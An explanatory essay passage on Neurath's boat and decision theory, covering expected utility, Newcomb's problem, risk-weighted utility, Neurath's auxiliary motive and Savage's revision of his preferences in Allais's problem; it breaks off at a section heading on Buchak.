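# Neurath's Boat and Decision Theory: Revising a Way of Choosing While Relying on It

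## What is Neurath's boat, and what is a decision theory?

Neurath's boat is an image of how people can improve a body of beliefs they cannot step outside. It comes from Otto Neurath, a philosopher and social scientist born in Vienna in 1882. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Otto Neurath* lists anti-foundationalism among his main positions, meaning that he denied that knowledge rests on beliefs that are safe from all revision. He used the image several times. The version people usually quote is from *Anti-Spengler*, which dates from 1921 and appeared in English some fifty years later. There Neurath (1973) wrote that we are "like sailors who on the open sea must reconstruct their ship". The sailors cannot start again from the keel. When they remove a beam, they must replace it at once, while the rest of the ship holds them up. Using old timber and driftwood, they may eventually give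 the ship a wholly new shape, but only bit by bit.

Neurath meant this as a contrast with René Descartes, who compared his opinions to a building in the *Discourse on the Method* (1637) and the *Meditations* (1641). Descartes proposed to demolish the whole building and rebuild it on foundations he could not doubt. That plan requires firm ground and somewhere to stand during the rebuilding, and Neurath thought we have neither.

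The sailors can replace any beam, so if they work for long enough, they could end up with a ship that shares no timber with the one they set out in. But they can't remove everything at once. Their repairs also may not make the ship better, because they judge which beams are rotten while standing on other beams that may be rotten too.

In these lines Neurath was writing about knowledge, although the essay is also about action (anyone who waits for perfect insight before acting, he thought, will never act). His image can also be applied to a way of choosing that needs repair. Suppose someone makes every large decision by listing pros and cons, and begins to suspect that the lists mislead her. Whether to give them up is itself a large decision. If she uses a list to make it, she relies on the method she distrusts. If she decides some other way, she has already given up the lists, and it is unclear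 on what grounds. Can anyone replace a way of choosing by using it?

A different question is what a person should do when she is unsure which way of choosing is right. She has read the arguments for several methods and finds some force in each, but she must make a decision by Friday.

To answer both questions, we need a more exact account of what a way of choosing is. Decision theory, a field that philosophers share with economists and statisticians, provides one.

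### Acts, states and outcomes

A decision theory is a set of claims about which act a person ought to choose, given what she believes and what she values. Theorists usually divide a decision into acts, states and outcomes. The *acts* are the options open to her. The *states* are the ways the world might be that affect the result but that she cannot control, and exactly one of them is actual. An *outcome* is what she gets from a particular act in a particular state.

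Thoma's handbook chapter *Decision Theory* uses the example of a person who wonders whether to live on a boat and sail the Caribbean for a year. She has two possible acts (go, or stay in her home town), and for simplicity there are only two states (the boat is seaworthy, or it is not). The description also includes her credences and utilities. A *credence* is how confident a person is in a claim, expressed as a probability, and here she is 50% confident that the boat is seaworthy. A *utility* is a number for how much she values an outcome.

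| | Boat seaworthy (50%) | Boat not seaworthy (50%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live on the boat | 200 | 20 | 110 |
| Stay at home | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The *expected utility* of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For living on the boat that is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110. In general, for an act Aᵢ and states S₁ to Sₘ,

EU(Aᵢ) = p(S₁) · u(Oᵢ₁) + p(S₂) · u(Oᵢ₂) + … + p(Sₘ) · u(Oᵢₘ)

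where p(Sⱼ) is her credence in the state Sⱼ and u(Oᵢⱼ) is the utility of the outcome that Aᵢ yields in that state. According to expected utility theory, she should choose an act for which this sum is as high as possible. So she should go, though not by a wide margin. If her credence that the boat is seaworthy dropped below four ninths, or about 44%, staying at home would come out ahead.

None of this determines what she should want. Thoma explains that many defenders of expected utility theory present it as an account of instrumental rationality, or taking suitable means to whatever ends one has. Others read it as a condition on having coherent ends at all. On both readings, someone who hates the sea can follow the theory as faithfully as someone who loves it, using different numbers in the table.

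### Newcomb's problem

The boat example tacitly assumes that the person's decision has no bearing on whether the hull is sound, so a single credence for each state will do for both acts. When her choice is evidence about the state, it is no longer clear that a single credence will do. The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

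A person faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is closed and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the closed box alone (*one-boxing*) or take both (*two-boxing*). Yesterday a predictor forecast her choice, and put the million in the closed box if it forecast that she would one-box, but left the box empty otherwise. The predictor is 99% reliable, both with people who one-box and people who two-box. She knows all this, and nobody will touch the boxes before she chooses.

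| | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that her utility is simply the money. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. In place of a single credence for each state, an evidential decision theorist uses the credence in the state given that one performs the act. Taking only the closed box would be strong evidence that it is full, and taking both would be strong evidence that it is empty:

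One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher expected value under EDT as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act that can be expected to cause the best outcome. A causal decision theorist notes that the million is already in the box or already absent, and that nothing the person does now can change which. Let q be her credence that the box is full. One-boxing is then worth q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing yields $1,000 more whether the box is full or empty, so she can prefer it without knowing q.

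The two camps accept each other's arithmetic but disagree about which probabilities to use in it. One-boxers point out that people who choose as they do mostly leave with $1 million, whereas two-boxers mostly leave with $1,000. Two-boxers reply that this compares people whose closed boxes held different amounts. Nearly everyone who took both boxes faced an empty closed box, so $1,000 was the most they could get, and they would have left with nothing if they had taken only the closed box. Two-boxers add that a friend who could see inside the closed box would hope the chooser took both, whatever it contained.

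Other cases challenge EDT. Suppose that a gene both inclines people to smoke and causes cancer, and that smoking itself is harmless. Smoking would then be evidence that a person has the gene, but it would do her no harm. It seems foolish to give up a pleasure merely to avoid such evidence. On CDT, a person who enjoys smoking should smoke, but on a simple application of EDT she should abstain. Evidential decision theorists reply that someone who has noticed her own craving already has the evidence, and smoking adds none. Whether that reply works for every case of this kind is disputed.

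*Functional decision theory* (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, aims to recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the gene case. Under FDT, a person chooses as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. Two calculators of the same make will show the same answer to 7 × 8, although neither causes the other's answer. Suppose the predictor made the forecast by modelling her decision procedure. The procedure then runs twice, once in the predictor's model yesterday and once in her head today, so she should not hold the first result fixed while she varies the second. She should compare what follows if the procedure yields "one box" with what follows if it yields "two boxes", and the values are again $990,000 and $11,000. In the gene case nobody has modelled her procedure, so her decision to smoke fixes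 nothing about her genes, and she can go ahead. FDT's weakness is that this comparison requires her to consider outputs her procedure does not yield. A procedure that in fact yields "one box" does so as a matter of logic, so it is hard to say what would be true if it yielded something else, and no account of this is generally accepted.

### Theories that differ over risk

Decision theorists disagree about which probabilities to use in Newcomb's problem. They also disagree about what to do with probabilities once they have them. For example, a fair coin toss pays $100 on heads and $0 on tails, and utility again equals money. How much is the toss worth?

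Under expected utility theory, the toss is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. *Maximin* ranks each act by its worst possible outcome, which for the toss is $0, so under maximin the toss is worth 0. Someone who follows maximin would rather have one dollar for certain. She would still prefer the dollar if the coin came up tails only once in a million tosses, because the ranking doesn't depend on how likely the worst outcome is.

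The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a theory with room for positions in between, *risk-weighted expected utility*. Arrange the possible outcomes from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ. Begin with the utility of the worst, which the person will get at least. Then add each step up to the next outcome, but multiply the step by a weight that depends on her chance of getting that far:

REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂) · [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ) · [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

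Here Pₖ is the probability of getting xₖ or something better, and r is a function that describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility. If r is zero for every probability below 1, it reduces to maximin. If r(p) = p², any improvement that isn't certain gets a weight smaller than its probability, and the coin toss is worth 0 + (0.5)² × (100 − 0) = 25. A person with this r who could have $40 for certain should therefore take it, while someone who maximises expected utility should toss the coin.

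An expected utility theorist can also make sense of a person who would swap the toss for $25, by supposing that each extra dollar matters less to her than the last. If the utility of her winnings is their square root, the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is also the utility of $25. One choice therefore does not show which rule a person follows, but a second may. If both results increase by $100, so that the toss pays $100 or $200, the person with the square-root utility values it at about $146, and the person who squares her probabilities values it at $125.

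The disagreement about risk is independent of the disagreement about causes. A person can weight for risk with r(p) = p² and also use evidential credences, so that one-boxing in Newcomb's problem is worth $980,100 to her and two-boxing $1,100. Someone who follows maximin will take both boxes for a reason unrelated to causation, since the least she can get is $1,000 with both boxes and nothing with one.

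### Framework, rule and procedure

A person who wants to change how she makes decisions might want to change the framework for representing her beliefs and options, the rule for choosing an act, or the procedure she actually follows.

The framework is the table and what goes into its rows and columns. Thoma concedes that her two-by-two table is far too crude, since anyone considering a year at sea will care about money as well as storm damage. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory made such tables standard, wanted the descriptions of states and outcomes to include everything that might matter to the person choosing. He called the result a "grand world" problem. Real people solve coarser versions, called small worlds. The philosopher James Joyce holds that this is rational to the extent that the person has good reason to believe the full problem would give the same answer.

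The choice of framework can determine whether one-boxing or two-boxing comes out ahead before any argument about causes and evidence begins. If we use the states "the closed box is full" and "the closed box is empty" in Newcomb's problem, and give each state a single credence, as Savage did, two-boxing wins by $1,000. If we instead use the states "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", at 99% and 1%, the same formula yields $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. A causal decision theorist will object that the second pair are not states in the required sense, because whether the predictor is right depends in part on what the person does now. That seems correct, but seeing it requires a view about causation. Richard Jeffrey offered a different framework, in which acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, things that can be true or false. With credences that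 are conditional on the act, an act has the same value however one divides up the states, which decision theorists call partition invariance. This removes the ambiguity in Newcomb's problem in favour of one-boxing, since Jeffrey's formula is the one that evidential decision theorists use.

How much a rule can forbid also depends on how finely the framework divides outcomes. Suppose that someone prefers b to a, c to b, and a to c. Expected utility theory excludes these preferences because they are circular. She can reply that a is a different outcome when the alternative is b (a₁) than when it is c (a₂), so her preferences are not circular after all. Thoma reports the worry that this reply is always available, in which case the rule would exclude nothing. John Broome's remedy is to add the requirement that a rational person be indifferent between some outcomes, however she labels them. If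 a₁ and a₂ are such a pair, her preferences are circular again.

Most of the theories above are about the rule, which picks an act (or several, if they tie) once the person has set out the decision in some framework. Someone who moves from expected utility to maximin, or from EDT to CDT, changes the rule.

The procedure is how she actually decides, such as by listing pros and cons, following a rule of thumb, or phoning a sensible friend. It need not involve the rule at all. Thoma distinguishes using expected utility theory as a standard for judging whether acts are rational from using it as a guide for deciding. She allows that it could be a good standard but a bad guide, if most people are poor at working out expected utilities and do better with simple heuristics. Herbert Simon drew a similar distinction between substantive and procedural rationality. So a person can overhaul her procedure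 while keeping her rule. Thoma goes further than Joyce and suggests that someone might sometimes do well to decide from a small table even when she is fairly certain that the full one would give a different answer, because the small table's answer is close enough that the difference doesn't justify the extra thinking. Anyone who does this has judged one procedure better than another, and must have used some procedure to reach that judgement.

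How much of Neurath's boat a person can still stand on depends on which of the three she doubts. If she distrusts her procedure, she can check its results against her rule, slowly and on paper if need be, but if she distrusts the rule itself, that check is unavailable or at least doesn't settle anything.

### How philosophers divide

Surveys of professional philosophers suggest that it is reasonable to be unsure about the rule. David Bourget and David Chalmers ran the first in November 2009 through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, and 931 philosophers from 99 departments took part. According to PhilPapers' *Preliminary Survey results*, 292 of them (31.4%) accepted or leaned towards two-boxing and 198 (21.3%) towards one-boxing. The remaining 441 gave some other response, including people who skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough.

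Bourget and Chalmers sent the second survey, in 2020, to a much broader population, and 1,785 people completed it (*Philosophers on Philosophy*, 2023). This time 39.0% favoured two boxes and 31.2% one box. The one-box figure is ten points higher than it was eleven years earlier, but the two figures were not calculated the same way. The 2020 percentages leave out the 714 people who skipped the question or said they were unfamiliar with it, and so are based on the remaining 1,071 (PhilPapers, *Survey Results*). Bourget and Chalmers warn against comparing the figures directly, for this and other reasons, and give a fairer comparison that covers only departments like those surveyed in 2009 and counts answers the same way for both years.

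| | 2009 | 2020, comparable departments | 2020, everyone who knew the problem and answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two boxes | 31.4% | 31.2% | 39.0% |
| One box | 21.3% | 20.1% | 31.2% |
| Other | 47.4% | 48.7% | 30.2% |

The fair comparison is among people who took part in both years, and their support for each option barely changed. Support for two-boxing went from 35.0% to 33.5%, and support for one-boxing from 23.1% to 21.7%. Specialists lean more clearly towards two-boxing. Of 31 decision theorists in the 2009 survey, 19 favoured two-boxing and 8, about a quarter, favoured one-boxing, though this is a very small group.

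The surveys show that people who know the problem well still disagree about it, so anyone who is certain of her own answer should have some explanation of where the others went wrong. The figures are no argument for either answer. Bourget and Chalmers themselves decline to treat their results as a guide to the truth, because they think it unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth. If anything, the surveys understate the disagreement, because the question was about boxes and not about theories. A one-boxer may accept EDT or FDT, and a two-boxer probably accepts CDT but could have reached her answer by maximin. Neither survey included a question about how to weigh risk.

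## What did Neurath say about choices that reasoning cannot settle?

On 27 January 1913, Neurath lectured to the Philosophical Society of the University of Vienna on how people decide when reasoning cannot settle the matter. The lecture was published that year as "The Lost Wanderers of Descartes and the Auxiliary Motive". The boat image comes from his other writings, but he already made the argument behind it in this lecture and applied it directly to decisions.

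### The travellers in the forest

The wanderers come from the third part of Descartes's *Discourse on the Method*. Descartes planned to doubt everything he could, but he had to go on living in the meantime, so he gave himself a few provisional rules. These included obeying the laws and customs of his country and sticking to a course of action once he had settled on it, even if his grounds were doubtful. He compared himself to travellers lost in a forest. They should walk as straight as they can in one direction, even if they chose it by chance, rather than turn one way and then another or, worse, stay put. They will then at least arrive somewhere, probably somewhere better than the middle of a forest.

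The travellers have no reason to prefer north to east, but they do have a good reason to pick a direction arbitrarily and keep to it rather than hesitate. Suppose a traveller stands at the centre of a circular forest with a radius of 5 km. If she walks straight, she is out after 5 km. If she picks a new direction at random after every kilometre, she will walk at least 25 km on average, because the average square of her distance from the start grows by only one square kilometre per leg and has to reach at least 25 by the time she gets out.

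Descartes lived by provisional rules, but he allowed them only in practical life. In inquiry he meant to accept nothing he could doubt. Some summaries of Neurath's essay wrongly say that Descartes rejected provisional rules for action. As Don Howard explains in *Lost Wanderers in the Forest of Knowledge*, Neurath's complaint was that Descartes thought science could do without such ungrounded decisions.

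### Why thinking needs provisional rules too

Neurath starts from the idea that every statement about the world tacitly relies on countless others, and that whether any one of them is correct depends on the rest. A thinker therefore can't set aside the doubtful statements and build up from the certain ones. She can vary her concepts but can't discard them, and any attempt to renew them from the bottom up will be "a child of the concepts at hand". Howard traces this view to the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who held that experiments test groups of hypotheses together, so more than one theory can be consistent with logic and experience.

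Monika Poettinger (2017), in *The Uses of Rationality*, identifies two further steps in Neurath's argument. A person can use reasoning to replace one or a few of her beliefs, but a lifetime is too short to replace them all that way. She may also face two systems of thought that are both free of logical flaws, and then nothing within either system can settle the choice between them.

In the *Discourse*, Descartes compared his provisional rules to temporary lodgings where he could live while he rebuilt his house. Neurath in effect denied that a thinker has anything to rely on apart from what is being rebuilt. If Neurath was right, Descartes's arrangement fails.

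### The auxiliary motive and its counterfeit

The travellers start moving by using what Neurath called an *auxiliary motive*, meaning whatever a person uses to settle a choice once her insight has left several options open. Drawing lots is the simplest example. Suppose someone has compared two flats on everything she cares about, can't rank them, and will lose both if she doesn't answer tonight. She can toss a coin to secure one of them, even though the toss gives her no information about the flats.

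Michael Stoeltzner (2001), in *An Auxiliary Motive for Buridan's Ass*, places this problem in an old debate about choice without preference. Buridan's ass stands midway between two equally good bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. According to Stoeltzner, Neurath's novelty was to find the same predicament in science and to ask how a society might organise the drawing of lots. In a companion chapter, *Otto Neurath 1913–1915* (2001), Stoeltzner gives the example of the wave and particle theories of light, which competed from the seventeenth century to the nineteenth. He describes auxiliary motives as procedures that add no new content to the question. Tossing a coin and throwing dice are the purest examples, but people can also use voting, instinct or analogy for this purpose.

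Other readers understand the term more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts values and conventions as auxiliary motives, alongside pure procedures such as drawing lots. Howard thinks social and political values became prominent among them, though Neurath was much more explicit about this in later years than in 1913. The two readings differ in what they imply about a person's reasons. If one economic theory would serve her political ends better than its rival, she has at least a practical reason to prefer it, whereas a coin toss gives her no reason to think the option it picks is better. The narrow reading fits the forest example more closely.

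In Poettinger's account, Neurath lists ways people have always ended indecision, including dice, tradition, instinct, religion, oracles and horoscopes. Modern people can't operate modern technology by such methods and increasingly trust reasoning instead. They then risk claiming to have reasoned their way to conclusions that their information doesn't support. Neurath called this *pseudorationalism*, the pretence that insight always suffices. Someone who keeps adding items to a list of pros and cons until one side wins, and then reports that the list decided the matter, is a pseudorationalist. Neurath suspected that the habit has the same unconscious sources as superstition, and he thought it led partly to self-deception and partly to hypocrisy. He did not think this counted against reasoning, and wrote that the chief triumph of rationalism is "the clear recognition of the limits of actual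 insight".

It is hard to know when one has reached those limits. Judging that reasoning can't settle a choice takes reasoning too, and a person can get it wrong by tossing a coin too early or by calculating after there is nothing left to calculate. For example, someone who finds the arguments for one-boxing and two-boxing equally good still has a consideration she hasn't used if she thinks more money is at stake on one side than on the other.

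Hans Reichenbach, another leading logical empiricist, thought that Neurath's side of the debate had exaggerated how much of knowledge rests on decisions. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938) he proposed that philosophers put up a signpost for "the wanderer in the forest of knowledge". They would list the possible decisions, along with the further decisions each one entails, and let the wanderer choose. Many apparently free choices follow from earlier ones. A person who has adopted maximin, for instance, has already committed herself to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Reichenbach did not name Neurath, but Howard identifies him as the target from the history of their disputes. Howard also calls Reichenbach's position another species of pseudorationalism. That seems harsh, since Reichenbach did not claim that insight settles everything and left the choice of path to the wanderer. He and Neurath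 disagreed about how much remains to be chosen after tracing the entailments, and how much it matters. For Reichenbach, two theories that fit all the same observations differ only as metric units differ from English ones. Neurath thought the difference could be large, especially for people trying to bring about particular social ends.

Neurath kept to this view. In a 1930 passage that María Inés Prono quotes in her study of his pluralism, he wrote that action overcomes the ambiguities scientific argument leaves, and that nobody can give a logical reason for the preference an action expresses. In one of his last papers, from 1946, he added that we can't test beforehand how useful a scientific technique will be. This presumably applies to a technique of choosing too.

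### What Neurath used the boat to argue

The boat also first appeared in 1913, in an essay on the economics of war. In it, Neurath attacked economists who claimed to have built a complete and faultless system, and called such system-builders "born liars". He argued that nobody can derive everything else from a few indisputable statements, because errors enter through both the premises and the later steps, even if we discard our earlier beliefs first. He thought we could keep aiming for a perfect system but never reach it.

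By 1921 Neurath's opponent was Oswald Spengler, whose *The Decline of the West* described cultures as organisms that grow and decay on a fixed course. In the lines about beams and driftwood, Neurath explained why a thinker has to let new concepts grow out of old ones. He thought concepts form networks too large for anyone to survey at once, so she can't take one out and perfect it separately.

The 1932 version, in "Protocol Statements", is more radical. Protocol statements are the reports of observation against which scientists check their theories. Rudolf Carnap, Neurath's colleague in the Vienna Circle, had treated reports of immediate experience as a starting point that needs no checking. Neurath replied that there are no such starting points, and this time he said that the sailors can never take the ship apart in dry dock and rebuild it from the best components. In his own deliberately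 cumbersome model of a protocol, Otto reports at 3:17 that at 3:16 he told himself that at 3:15 he had perceived a table in the room. Once we spell out who observed what, and when, we can see several places where the report might be wrong. Scientists may therefore reject a protocol that conflicts with a theory and keep the theory, an idea the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Neurath Principle. In decision theory, the closest equivalent to a protocol is a confident verdict about a case, such as that the smoker with the harmless habit should go on smoking. If the parallel holds, a person may give up such a verdict to keep a principle, or give up a principle to keep the verdict.

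Neurath returned to the boat in 1944, in a version that Poettinger quotes at length. The sailors now want to turn a clumsy vessel into a slender one during a storm. They have to avoid opening a leak, they don't always agree about the new design, and nobody can foresee how it will end. The sailors in the earlier version only had to stay afloat, but these sailors also have to decide what sort of ship they want while they work on it.

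### Quine's boat and Lorenzen's swimmers

Most English-speaking philosophers know the boat from Willard Van Orman Quine, who put Neurath's sailors at the front of *Word and Object* (1960). Quine wrote that "the philosopher and the scientist are in the same boat", meaning that philosophers have no position outside current science from which to judge it. He added that the boat stays afloat because each alteration leaves most of it intact. He had already argued in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951) that no statement, not even a law of logic, is immune to revision.

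Susan Haack argued in *Deviant Logic* (1974) that people can coherently argue for a change in logic even though they have to use some logic to do it. She compared them to people rebuilding a raft while afloat on it. This seems right as far as it goes, because someone can rely on a principle now without committing to keep it.

Quine had another reason not to worry about the circle. Howard explains that Quine thought it harmless to use science to study science as long as the goal is to describe how people get from sensory input to theories, not to justify the theories. Someone wondering how to choose can't rely on this reason, because an accurate description of how she makes decisions doesn't tell her whether to keep making them that way, which she needs to know by Friday.

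The German philosopher Paul Lorenzen rejected the image's central restriction in "Methodical Thinking" (1968). He argued that if the ship has never been able to land, someone must have built it at sea. Our ancestors must have been able to swim, and must have put together a first raft from driftwood. Later generations improved it into a ship so comfortable that we now lack the courage to jump into the water and start again. Lorenzen thought philosophers should do this, at least in their imagination, by supposing they have no language and retracing, step by step, how one could build up methodical thinking.

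Neurath could reply with the remark about the child of the concepts at hand. A sailor who dives off a ship, unlike an ancestor who never had one, knows what a hull is for and which knots hold, and she judges whether the new raft is sound by standards she learned on board. Lorenzen's ancestors show at most that people without a method can develop one, not that someone who has a method can set it aside and choose a better one without it. His exercise may still be worth doing, because retracing the steps can show which parts of a method depend on which, but philosophers would be relying on their existing methods while they did it. And a person who suspends her whole way of choosing will still do one thing or another in the meantime.

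### Stanovich's Neurathian bootstrap

The psychologist Keith Stanovich applied the boat to a person's standards of rationality in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004). He focused on memes, units of culture that spread from mind to mind by copying. Some memes spread because they help the people who hold them, but others spread only because they are good at spreading, and may be useless or even harmful to those people. Stanovich compared this second kind to rotten planks. The standards a person would use to detect them are also memes, so she cannot start from standards that are free of the same problem.

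Stanovich's remedy is a *Neurathian bootstrap*. A person first provisionally accepts certain large clusters of memes, such as science and logic, as sound and uses them to test her other beliefs. Later she tests those clusters in turn, relying on the beliefs that have passed. The more thoroughly she has tested her beliefs and these clusters against each other, the more confident she can be that none of those remaining is unsound.

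This is the closest any of these writers comes to a procedure for checking a way of choosing, but the last step needs a condition that the boat image doesn't include. Suppose someone checks her horoscope against tarot cards and the cards against her horoscope, and reads both so generously that they always agree. However often she repeats the test, she learns nothing from it. Agreement between two standards is evidence for them only if one could have failed when judged by the other. Likewise, a person who tests her rule for choosing by asking whether she would choose it needs to ask whether the rule could have failed that test.

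### What the boat implies about choosing

Applied to choice, the boat supports the fairly modest claim that whenever a person revises one part of how she chooses, she relies on some other part without testing it at that moment. Someone who distrusts her lists of pros and cons can check how her past decisions turned out, but then she relies on her memory and on the assumption that what worked before will work again. She may examine that assumption next month. So she can't question her whole way of choosing at once, but that doesn't make any part of it permanently exempt from question.

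Neurath's image doesn't determine which part to replace first, and the order can matter. Suppose a woman makes her decisions partly by instinct and partly on a friend's advice. Her instinct is that the friend is unreliable, and the friend advises her to ignore her instincts. If she relies on her instinct first, she stops listening to the friend, but if she relies on the advice first, she stops trusting her instinct. The image allows both revisions, yet they leave her with different ways of choosing, each sound by its own standards. Quine's preference for changes that leave most things intact partly answers this, though it favours whatever way of choosing one happens to have inherited.

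It is also unclear whether every part can be replaced in time, since some may be necessary for any repair. If a person lost the disposition to act on her conclusions, she could not restore it by concluding that she ought to. Even if each part is replaceable in principle, she may need to use the ship before she has inspected all of it, since Neurath pointed out in 1913 that a lifetime isn't long enough. If inspection doesn't show which beam is worst, she can still choose the first one to replace by drawing lots, as he advised the wanderers to do.

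## How does a person revise a principle of choice while still using it?

Neurath's sailors have no instructions about which of two beams to replace when the beams don't fit together. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed an answer for rules of reasoning in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He argued that rules of logic, and rules for drawing general conclusions from observed cases, are justified by fitting the inferences we accept, and that those inferences are justified by fitting our rules. When a rule and an inference conflict, we drop the one we are more willing to give up. Goodman admitted that this is circular but thought it harmless, because we can use each to correct the other.

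John Rawls applied the idea to morality in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called the end state *reflective equilibrium*. A person begins with her considered judgements, the ones she makes calmly, knowing the relevant facts and with nothing to gain from the answer. She looks for principles that would account for them. When some don't fit, she changes sometimes a principle and sometimes a judgement until they agree. Philosophers call the equilibrium *narrow* if she has only fitted principles to her own judgements, and *wide* if she has also considered rival principles and the arguments for them. In *Notes on Practical Reasoning*, Harman (2011) describes people making this kind of mutual adjustment when they decide what to do as well as what to believe. They try to make their beliefs and plans fit together while changing as little as possible.

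Suppose a person accepts maximin and then notices that she crosses a busy road every morning to buy coffee. The worst that can happen on the road is death, and the worst at home is, say, a headache, so under maximin she should stay at home. She could give up the coffee, but she will more likely give up maximin. In doing so she relies on her untested judgement that the coffee is worth the risk.

### Allais's problem

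The best-known case of this kind in decision theory began over lunch. In May 1952 the American statistician Leonard Savage was at a conference in Paris to present his axioms for expected utility theory. As Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, recount, the French economist Maurice Allais invited him to make two hypothetical choices. In Savage's later version, with the prizes in dollars, they are:

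- Gamble 1 is $500,000 for certain. Gamble 2 is a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.
- Gamble 3 is an 11% chance of $500,000 and otherwise nothing. Gamble 4 is a 10% chance of $2,500,000 and otherwise nothing.

Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. According to the blog post *The Noble Savage* (2010), so did more than half of the people Allais questioned and about a third of the blogger's students. Savage's explanation was that people don't want to take any risk of ending up with nothing when they could have a large fortune for certain. Between Gambles 3 and 4, they will probably get nothing either way, and the chances of winning are nearly equal, so the bigger prize looks better.

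These preferences conflict with expected utility theory whatever the person's utilities are. If she prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, then

u($500,000) > 0.10 · u($2,500,000) + 0.89 · u($500,000) + 0.01 · u($0)

and subtracting 0.89 · u($500,000) from both sides leaves

0.11 · u($500,000) > 0.10 · u($2,500,000) + 0.01 · u($0).

If she prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, then

0.10 · u($2,500,000) + 0.90 · u($0) > 0.11 · u($500,000) + 0.89 · u($0)

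and subtracting 0.89 · u($0) leaves the same inequality the other way round.

The source of the conflict is easier to see if we imagine, as Savage did, a lottery in which someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets at random.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
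| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

The principle at stake is Savage's *sure-thing principle*. He illustrates it with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property shortly before a presidential election. The businessman would buy it if he knew that the Republican was going to win, and also if he knew that the Democrat was, so he should buy it without waiting for the result. More generally, suppose that a person would prefer one act to another if she knew that some event was going to happen, and that she doesn't regard the event as virtually impossible. Suppose also that she would not prefer the other act if she knew that the event wasn't going to happen. Then she should prefer the first act while she is still unsure.

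In Allais's problem, let the event be that the ticket is one of the first eleven. If she knew that it wasn't, she would have nothing to choose between, because Gambles 1 and 2 pay the same on all the other tickets, as do Gambles 3 and 4. If she knew that it was, both choices would be between $500,000 for certain and ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. Under the sure-thing principle, she should choose Gambles 1 and 3 if she prefers the certain sum, choose Gambles 2 and 4 if she prefers the chance of more, and be indifferent in both choices if she has no preference. The principle therefore rules out preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 while also preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3.

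Dietrich and colleagues point out that the sure-thing principle is not one of Savage's axioms. It refers to what a person would prefer if she knew something, and Savage's basic terms don't include that notion. The corresponding axiom, P2, is that a preference between two acts should stay the same if we replace an outcome they share with another shared outcome. Savage used the informal principle to argue for P2, so he was already relying on something outside his formal theory.

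### What Savage changed and what he kept

Savage could not easily ignore the conflict, since he had offered his axioms as a standard for his own decisions. He wrote in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that someone who has tentatively accepted a theory must study the cases where it seems to lead her astray. In each case she must decide by reflection whether to keep her first impression or accept what the theory implies. Goodman published his very similar method a year later.

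He reasoned that his choice of gamble wouldn't matter if the ticket drawn was numbered from 12 to 100, so he could concentrate on the first eleven tickets. He found that he wouldn't exchange an outright gift of $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. He therefore kept his preference for Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 and reversed the other, now preferring Gamble 3 to Gamble 4. He still felt drawn to his original preferences, but he thought he had corrected an error. He compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio because the total of $2,228.41 seems hardly any higher. The man then realises that if he already had the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio.

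Savage could not have determined from the theory alone which preference to change. The theory rules out holding both preferences, but he could have satisfied it just as well by keeping Gamble 4 and switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. He decided based on his own taste for the gift.

The philosopher John Broome doubts that people can generally reason their way from "rationality requires this" to doing what it requires. A person may be convinced that her preferences should be consistent but have no way of reasoning that makes them so. Consistency requires her to lack certain combinations of preferences, but on Broome's account reasoning can only end in an attitude, not in the absence of one. It is also unclear whether she can acquire a preference by deciding to have it. Dietrich and colleagues argue that Savage's reasoning avoids these difficulties because he thought about tickets and money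 and never used the premise that rationality requires P2. If they are right, a person can test a principle of choice, as Neurath's image requires, by reasoning that doesn't start from that principle.

Savage also relied on how he drew the table. Allais had described the gambles only by their probabilities, which fit many different tables. Suppose Gamble 4 pays out on tickets 12 to 21 instead of 2 to 11. The chance of each prize is unchanged, but Gambles 3 and 4 now differ on tickets beyond the eleventh, and the second choice no longer looks like a copy of the first. Savage could reply that only the probabilities matter, so we may use whichever table makes the structure clearest. This assumption is plausible, but he made it without testing it. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, points out a similar assumption, that a two-stage gamble is equivalent to a single gamble with the same final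 probabilities, and notes that people may be unable or unwilling to treat the two as the same.

### What Buchak changed and what she kept

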